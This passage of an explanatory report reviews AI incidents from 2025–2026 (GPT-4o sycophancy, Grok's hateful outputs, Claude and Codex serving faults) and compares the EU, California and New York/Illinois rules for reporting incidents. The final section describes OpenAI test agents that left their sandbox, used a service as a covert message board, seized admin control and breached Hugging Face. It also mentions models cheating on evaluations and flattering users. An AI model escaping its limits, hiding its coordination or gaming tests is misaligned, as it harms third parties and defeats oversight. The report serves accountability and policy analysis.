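The rollback returned users to a version from late March that, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, was also sycophantic. Neither post mentions this weakness. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. But the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. If the March version was already sycophantic, the April changes cannot be the whole root cause. Warning signs had also appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*,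 Adler, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI, questioned whether the rollback had solved the problem and pointed out that the company had not run the tests needed to find out. GPT-5, a less validating model, became the default in August.

### A habit that spread to the next model

By autumn 2025 OpenAI had introduced the promised choice of personalities. One of them, called "Nerdy", caused a training fault that OpenAI described in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI noticed this but was not especially alarmed. The word became even more common with GPT-5.4, and staff looked into it again.

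The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as all others. Staff then compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets, Nerdy's reward signal tended to score the answers with these words higher.

This did not explain why goblins also appeared in answers without the Nerdy instructions. Staff found that mentions rose over the course of training by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward makes the word more common, engineers reuse some of the model's own answers as training examples, and the next round of training makes the habit more general.

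OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins to Codex, its coding agent, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction. The habit is still in the model's weights. The goblin habit is harmless, but a dangerous one could spread in the same way, and a developer that suppressed it with an instruction would have to include the instruction in every product.

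### Changed instructions: Grok in May and July 2025

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed a change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

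According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, Grok was answering normally again after a few hours, but xAI did not say how an unauthorised person had got access to the system prompt or why nobody had noticed at first. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change a few months earlier, in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

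In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 11 July, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported, and this time it gave technical details. According to xAI's statement, reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, an update to software connected to Grok added old instructions to its current ones at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. xAI staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 pm, some 16 hours after the update.

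To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. It identified three instructions to Grok, which Willison quotes: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. xAI concluded that these instructions had led Grok to reinforce any views already in a thread, including hate speech.

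This post-mortem is better than the one in May because it identifies the lines responsible and explains how xAI found them. xAI also stressed that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, which is only partly convincing. None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler. Given the same mistake, a model that refused to praise Hitler whatever the tone of the thread would have produced only a few rude replies. Either the old instructions or the model's tendency to follow them that far could be the root cause, and xAI fixed only the instructions.

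The July incident also tested the promises xAI made in May. The extra checks were supposed to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, but this time the lines arrived through a change to other software. The monitoring team was supposed to catch bad answers at any hour, but xAI said it first noticed them the morning after the update. The company kept, at least in part, its promise to publish prompts. Willison noted on 15 July that xAI had shared details on GitHub of changes to the prompts of its new model, Grok 4. xAI made those changes partly because Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the internet, found the jokes about the July incident and answered "MechaHitler".

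### Serving faults: Claude in August 2025

A model can also get worse without any change to its weights or instructions. In early August 2025, users began to complain about Claude's answers, and Anthropic eventually found three separate faults in the systems that run it. Anthropic explained them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025.

The first fault, which began on 5 August, sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long texts, and those requests got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

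A fault in a small share of requests can affect many users. If every message had a 0.8% chance of being sent to the wrong server, independently of the others, a user who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of at least one bad answer ($1-0.992^{45} \approx 0.30$). The chances were not independent, however, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. Some users therefore had long runs of bad answers while others had none, which made their reports seem to contradict each other.

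The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context, so a question in English might get an answer containing a Thai greeting. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September and added tests for unexpected characters.

The third fault came from an attempted fix. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) from the candidates Claude picks from, and engineers added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. Some steps in the calculation used more precise numbers than others, so different steps could rank different tokens as the most probable. On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed code that corrected this and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

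But the workaround had been hiding a different bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and in some configurations it returned completely wrong results. The bug came and went depending on what else the server was doing and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic undid the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution. It also switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

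Anthropic gives several reasons why this took so long. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and a test that checks only the final answer may not detect the mistake. To protect users, Anthropic's privacy rules also restrict when staff can read conversations, especially those not sent in as feedback, so engineers often had a complaint without the conversation it was about. And because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, engineers could not trace the complaints to any one change. Nobody immediately connected a spike in complaints on 29 August with the change in traffic made that day.

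On 9 September, Anthropic confirmed two of the faults on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025), about five weeks after the first one began. It later promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing on its live systems, and tools for investigating complaints while protecting privacy.

To find these faults from a report, investigators would have needed to know which hardware handled the request and when, as well as the exact model version, because the same version was working properly on other servers.

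### Two coding assistants that seemed to get worse

OpenAI began collecting that kind of information a few weeks later. Users had been complaining about Codex since around mid-September 2025, when OpenAI launched a new model for it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found several smaller faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex was summarising long conversations more often to save space, and accuracy fell with each summary. A bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. During the investigation, OpenAI introduced a feedback command that let engineers trace a complaint to the hardware involved, and it moved all its staff to the same setup as its customers.

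The investigation missed at least one fault, although a team of OpenAI's best engineers had spent a week looking for such problems. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, describes how a release of 1 October began deleting certain settings before Codex ran other programs. Some scientific software could then no longer find the fast libraries it depended on, and one of his test calculations took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. The fault slowed down users' software but did not affect the model. The deletion happened before logging started, so the logs did not record it. Fitch's page is also an advertisement for his skills. He reported the fault on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release, and thanked him in the release notes.

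Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, again describes three separate faults:

- On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. Users preferred better answers, and it reversed the decision on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing what it was doing. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
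- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. Engineers later removed lines one by one and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the line on 20 April.

All three faults were in Claude Code and related products, and customers who used the models through the API were unaffected. Willison (2026) concluded that two months of complaints had been "grounded in real problems", although the models themselves had not caused them. Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. Many staff were using a different build, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug from them.

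According to InfoQ (2026), one user, Stella Laurenzo, had independently analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first, and that it was reasoning less deeply. Anthropic's post-mortem does not confirm all her claims, but a model that reasons less by default and loses its earlier reasoning could well behave this way.

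Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public build, run broad evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually. Six months earlier, after the Codex investigation, OpenAI had published the same lesson about staff using the public build.

### The faults compared, and the promises

The day counts in the table start when a faulty change reached users, which was 25 April for GPT-4o. The Codex faults had no common starting date, so the Codex count starts from the mid-September launch.

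| Fault | Who noticed | Days to rollback or fix | Days to post-mortem | Cause | Main promised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Users, after testers had doubts | 4 | 4 (short), 7 (long) | Training | Behavioural problems can block a launch |
| Grok, May 2025 | Users | Less than 1 | A few at most | Instructions | Published prompts, more review, constant monitoring |
| Grok, July 2025 | Users and staff | Less than 1 | 4 | Instructions, added by old code | More monitoring and checks before release |
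| Claude, August 2025 | Users | 30, 8 and 9 (first fix for each) | 43, 23 and 22 | Serving | Continuous evaluation of live systems |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Users | Varied | 46 | Serving and product software | Permanent team for real-world performance |
| Goblins, from November 2025 | Users and staff | About 120, then again in GPT-5.5 | More than 150 | Training | New tools for auditing behaviour |
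| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Users | 34, 15 and 4 | 50, 28 and 7 | A setting, product software and instructions | Staff on the public build, wider tests of prompts |

Users' complaints played a part in every case. The faults in instructions were the quickest to fix, because engineers can read a prompt, remove lines and see what changes. Serving faults took longer because they affected only some requests. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update quickly because it still had the earlier weights, but it could say only that each of several changes "may have played a part". It identified the cause of the goblin fault much more precisely, but this took months, and by then the next model had the fault too.

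Outsiders can check few of the promises. They can see that OpenAI introduced a choice of personalities and that xAI published prompts, but they cannot confirm that a published prompt is everything the model receives. They can look for release notes only for updates they know about, and they can test a new model for the old fault. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. GPT-5 still failed to pick up harmful patterns over long conversations.

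OpenAI's most important promise, to let behavioural problems block a launch, is hard to check because blocked launches usually leave no public trace. Anthropic's promise of more sensitive evaluations is also hard to judge. Its evaluations missed the Claude Code faults seven months later, but those faults were in the product, and the promise was mainly about serving systems.

The developer also decides which faults to cover in a post-mortem, what evidence to include and when to publish it. OpenAI explained the April version of GPT-4o at length, but not the March version it restored for users. Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, but readers cannot check this. Laurenzo and Fitch could investigate independently because coding agents run partly on the user's own computer. A ChatGPT user who suspected a change in April 2025 had only their own conversations and other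 people's screenshots as evidence.

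## The first AI reporting laws: what must be reported, and how soon, 2025 to mid-2026

Reporting laws limit a developer's freedom to choose which failures to explain and when. They apply only to events that meet a reporting threshold, and the first thresholds for AI are high. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) as of July 2025. California followed in September 2025, and New York and Illinois later passed similar laws.

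The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, although some older laws apply to them. CNA explained in September 2026 that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. All 50 states also require companies to notify people whose personal data a breach has exposed. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may not have to report it to anyone if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was affected.

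### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
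- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that companies have criticised this. For example, the outage in the invented case of the water company might not be "irreversible", because the water would come back once engineers corrected the pump setting. It might then not count unless it also seriously harmed someone's health or property. Other parts of the definition are broad: "indirectly" could cover a model whose wrong answer leads a doctor to prescribe a dangerous dose, and the clause on fundamental rights could cover software that unlawfully rejects job applicants without injuring anyone.

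The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists only outcomes, so it excludes near misses. It also excludes an agent's breach of its limits if the breach hurts nobody and infringes no rights. Article 55 sets duties to report serious incidents for the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 73 does so for high-risk systems.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the market. By default, this includes any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days and does not list what a report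 must contain (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) gives the details. Signing it is voluntary. Under *Article 55*, developers who follow neither the Code nor a European standard must show that they comply in some other adequate way.

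Commitment 9 of the Code sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Each deadline runs from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough to require a report. A developer that never looked for incidents would rarely become aware of one, so signatories also commit to checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to making it easier for users and other companies to report incidents. Developers still have more time than under the US crash order for automated vehicles, where even an unverified complaint starts the deadline.

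The first report covers seven items:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material available on the model's role
- what the developer has done or will do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The developer notes in the report anything it does not yet know. It sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The final report adds a root-cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs and other factors behind those outputs, and any safeguards that failed. The developer also reports related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses, so near misses reach the AI Office only as background to a serious incident.

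Because the root-cause analysis can wait for the final report, these stages largely answer the Frontier Model Forum's objection to early deadlines.

The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model's transfer of its own weights out of secure storage. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the Commission has said that serious incidents include such breaches, but this guidance is not binding. A developer could therefore argue that a breach that causes none of the four outcomes listed in the Act is reportable under the Code, which it signed voluntarily, but not under the Act.

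The AI Office must keep the reports confidential, including any trade secrets in them. The Commission published a template for the reports in November 2025, which makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. This assurance is much weaker than a safe harbour, because it does not stop the Commission from using what the developer wrote. The maximum fine for breaching the Act's reporting duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

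It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a developer uses only internally. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin once a model is on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as on the market if its developer builds it into its own product. An exception for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk, so some internal uses may well count. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model leaves a test environment and affects real systems, as happened in July 2026.

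### Article 73 and the delay for high-risk systems

High-risk systems are those that the Act regulates because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, their providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. They generally have 15 days, but only 10 after a death, and 2 after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms many people's interests. The deadline runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. If the deployer, which is an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, is slow to tell the provider, the provider may have little time left to report.

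The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73 requires providers of AI in medical devices to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most obligations for high-risk systems without mentioning Article 73, which contains the reporting duty. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026 in the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But Section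 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until it applies, no system is formally high-risk, so the reporting duty exists but probably binds nobody before December 2027.

The European Commission's final guidance on Article 73 was also late. It was due by August 2025 but was still missing in mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The draft published in September 2025 does not deal with general-purpose models under Article 55 (European Commission, 2025).

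### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, contains a much shorter set of reporting rules. They apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's default threshold. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications of an earlier model, so a series of updates can push a model over the threshold.

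A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It must still report to the Office within the 15 days, according to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

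The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. AGORA's text does not require the developer to state a cause or a correction. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but does not have to. The public can also report incidents, although the Office may choose not to review those reports.

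The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office can pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, it must also produce a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated information.

The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the act if they fail to do so. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the state can fine, while fines in the EU can reach 3%.

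SB 53 is clearer about internal use than the EU's rules are. Developers must report incidents whether or not they have released the model. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office, normally every three months.

### The four categories of critical safety incident

AGORA's text lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
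2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model tomorrow, the developer would not have to report it under the first item until someone was hurt. (The act's chapter on whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition that includes property damage, but it does not govern developers' reports.)

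"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

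The act sets a lower threshold for loss of control, where one injury is enough, but it does not define the term. An agent that ignored its instructions for a week but damaged only computers would not qualify.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and all its conditions must hold at once. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on an agent's intentions, and that developers may need more information to tell whether an incident shows increased risk. This also makes the deadline uncertain, because a developer whose staff are still debating whether a model deceived them could say it has not yet discovered a critical safety incident.

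The 24-hour rule does not lower the reporting threshold, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says a developer must immediately notify law enforcement if, for example, it detects that its model has helped someone develop a bioweapon. But on a literal reading, the act may not require this if the weapon has not yet hurt anyone, because the event would fit none of the four categories of critical safety incident unless the model also deceived its developer. Most developers would presumably call the police anyway.

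### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also apply to frontier developers, and Arnold and Llerena write that both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. The main difference from California's law is the reporting deadline, which Fischer and Presta put at 72 hours in both states. They also write that both laws take effect at the beginning of 2027.

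Arnold and Llerena say existing reporting laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. They also criticise limits on how far states can share companies' assessments of internal use, and say such information is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". A shorter deadline probably helps when an incident clearly qualifies, such as when someone has died. It does little in doubtful cases, because a developer that decides within three days that the event falls outside the definition does not have to report it.

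The table compares the deadlines for a first report.

| Regime | Who reports | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days from awareness of the model's involvement |
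| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days from the same point |
| | | Death | 10 days from the same point |
| | | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days from the same point |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or widespread infringement | 2 days from the provider's or deployer's awareness of the incident |
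| | | Death | 10 days from the same point |
| | | Any other serious incident | 15 days from the same point |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| | | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovery of that risk |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

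### The GPT-4o update under the EU and California tests

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 came before any of these duties applied. Suppose they had all been in force, and that GPT-4o was large enough for them to cover it. (OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used, so this is uncertain for California.)

OpenAI withdrew the update because it was faulty, so there was a malfunction, which meets the first part of the EU definition. The second part requires one of the four outcomes. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, but these are descriptions of behaviour. For a report to be due, the behaviour would have to have led to something like serious harm to a user's health, which under the Code includes mental health. If a user became seriously ill after ChatGPT encouraged a delusion, that could meet this test.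 A user's loss of $30,000 on a joke business plan might count as serious harm to property, but the wording is unclear.

If OpenAI had learned of such an illness on Sunday 27 April and suspected that the model was involved, it would have had to file its first report by 12 May, or by 7 May if the user had died. The company published its detailed post-mortem on 2 May, so it could easily have met either deadline.

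The final report's due date would have depended on when OpenAI resolved the incident. Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. If the rollback of 29 April was enough, the final report would have been due on 28 June. But the March version that OpenAI restored was apparently sycophantic too. If the incident was unresolved until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, OpenAI would have had to send several updates, one every four weeks, and then the final report in October. Those updates would have been useful because the AI Office could have asked whether the March version had the same fault.

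The update does not meet the California test in any category. Nobody had tampered with the weights. Flattery is not weapons assistance, an autonomous crime or an evasion of control, so it could not have counted as a catastrophic risk even if it had harmed thousands of users. Loss of control would be hard to argue because OpenAI replaced the model within days. The deception category requires deception of the developer, whereas the model flattered its users. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the update would not meet their tests either.

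The update would therefore not have led to a report in any of the three states. In the EU, it would have led to one only if OpenAI had learned that someone was seriously harmed and suspected a connection to the update.

### What happens when the model changes

The Code deals with versions better than the other regimes do. Its glossary says that one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and that "model" refers to the relevant version or versions as the context requires. A report on "the model involved" should therefore identify the version that failed. Naming the version would not have been enough for the serving faults in Claude in August 2025, which affected only some servers. A proper root-cause analysis should find such a difference between servers, but it might arrive months later.

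California does not require reports to identify the model or its version, so a developer may write only that "a frontier model" was involved. The Office of Emergency Services could then receive two reports about the same fault in successive versions and be unable to tell that they were related. Readers of the anonymous yearly summary would not be able to tell either.

Under the Code, a developer can add similar incidents to its report on the first one if they occur within the reporting timelines. This should help the AI Office see a repeated failure, if the developer recognises it. But a developer that releases models as often as Anthropic could launch two or three more models in the 60 days before the final report is due. Signatories must keep their incident records for at least five years, and descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after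 the model reaches the market. Neither rule requires them to keep a working copy of the version that failed.

Article 73 comes closest to protecting the evidence. A provider must inform the authorities before carrying out an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This does not forbid a rollback, and it should not, because users may need one quickly. It also seems not to cover routine updates unrelated to the investigation, although they can make the failure just as hard to reproduce.

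An update can also create new duties. In the EU, the rules for high-risk systems will apply to a system marketed before their new starting date only if its provider substantially modifies it after that date, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Signatories of the Code publish summaries of their models' risk reports, and of updates to those reports, where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They need not do this for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one.

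In California, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial, so OpenAI could probably have treated the GPT-4o update as too small to require a report. The transparency report does not have to mention earlier incidents or show that the developer has fixed their causes.

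### The case for a high threshold, and the reply

California's reporting threshold was partly a compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and industry groups opposed SB 53 or wanted amendments. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's supporters made concessions by limiting some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropping a requirement for independent audits. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, described the incidents that must be reported as "carefully defined".

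This approach has reasonable arguments in its favor. An agency that receives only a few serious reports can read all of them. Narrow duties also cost companies less, and SB 53's findings mention the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The findings also warn that incident reports may contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the wider strategy as starting with structured transparency, to build evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

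Arnold and Llerena reply that if developers have to report only mass harm or deaths, governments will learn little that they and the public don't already know. They also think the conditions for reporting deception are backwards, because a report should help establish whether an event was deceptive or dangerous, rather than require the developer to settle this before filing.

The first part of this reply is slightly too strong. The public might know that someone had died without knowing that a model was involved, and outsiders usually couldn't tell that a model had deceived its developer. But the main point seems right, and the arguments for a high threshold do not fit well with the rest of SB 53. A report of four items takes very little work to write, so a lower threshold would not add much. The act already keeps reports confidential, so the need for secrecy does not justify requiring fewer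 of them.

The argument about the volume of reports is more serious. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. If every such attempt required a report, the Office of Emergency Services would receive so many that it would learn almost nothing from them. Some filter is necessary, but it could depend on how surprising or dangerous the behaviour was, without requiring that someone be injured first.

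The committee wanted the reporting system to catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". It also quoted the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, which recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users to collect as much evidence as possible. California set up both channels, but three of the four categories apply only after harm has occurred. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November 2026 that no incident in which an agent escaped its limits had yet clearly met the definition.

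## The Hugging Face breach and its investigations, July and August 2026

The best-known incident in which AI agents escaped their limits happened in July 2026, during a routine OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Without being told to, some of the agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

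METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

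### From the first warning to the reports

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on an internal OpenAI service |
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the message board, but the evaluation continues |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic crashes the service, and OpenAI rebuilds it |
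| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
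| 21 July | OpenAI makes a public statement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model had powered the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

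The two companies made the connection three days later. OpenAI's staff were investigating an alert about their own systems when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, so the notification lag was less than a day. The detection lag was much longer. The agents reached the internet 11 days before the alert of 19 July and broke into Hugging Face eight days before it. A deadline that ran from discovery would not have counted any of that time. Arguably, OpenAI also discovered the problem in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, but did not recognise it.

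### The warnings inside OpenAI

The agents that OpenAI's team noticed in May had no approved way to contact each other, and they left messages on a service meant to supply software packages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym evaluation. They saw that agents were using the service both as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

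A week later, after the crash, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, kept the old storage, and closed the flaw the agents had used. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. Other responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised this failure to act on the early signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them should have triggered an earlier response.

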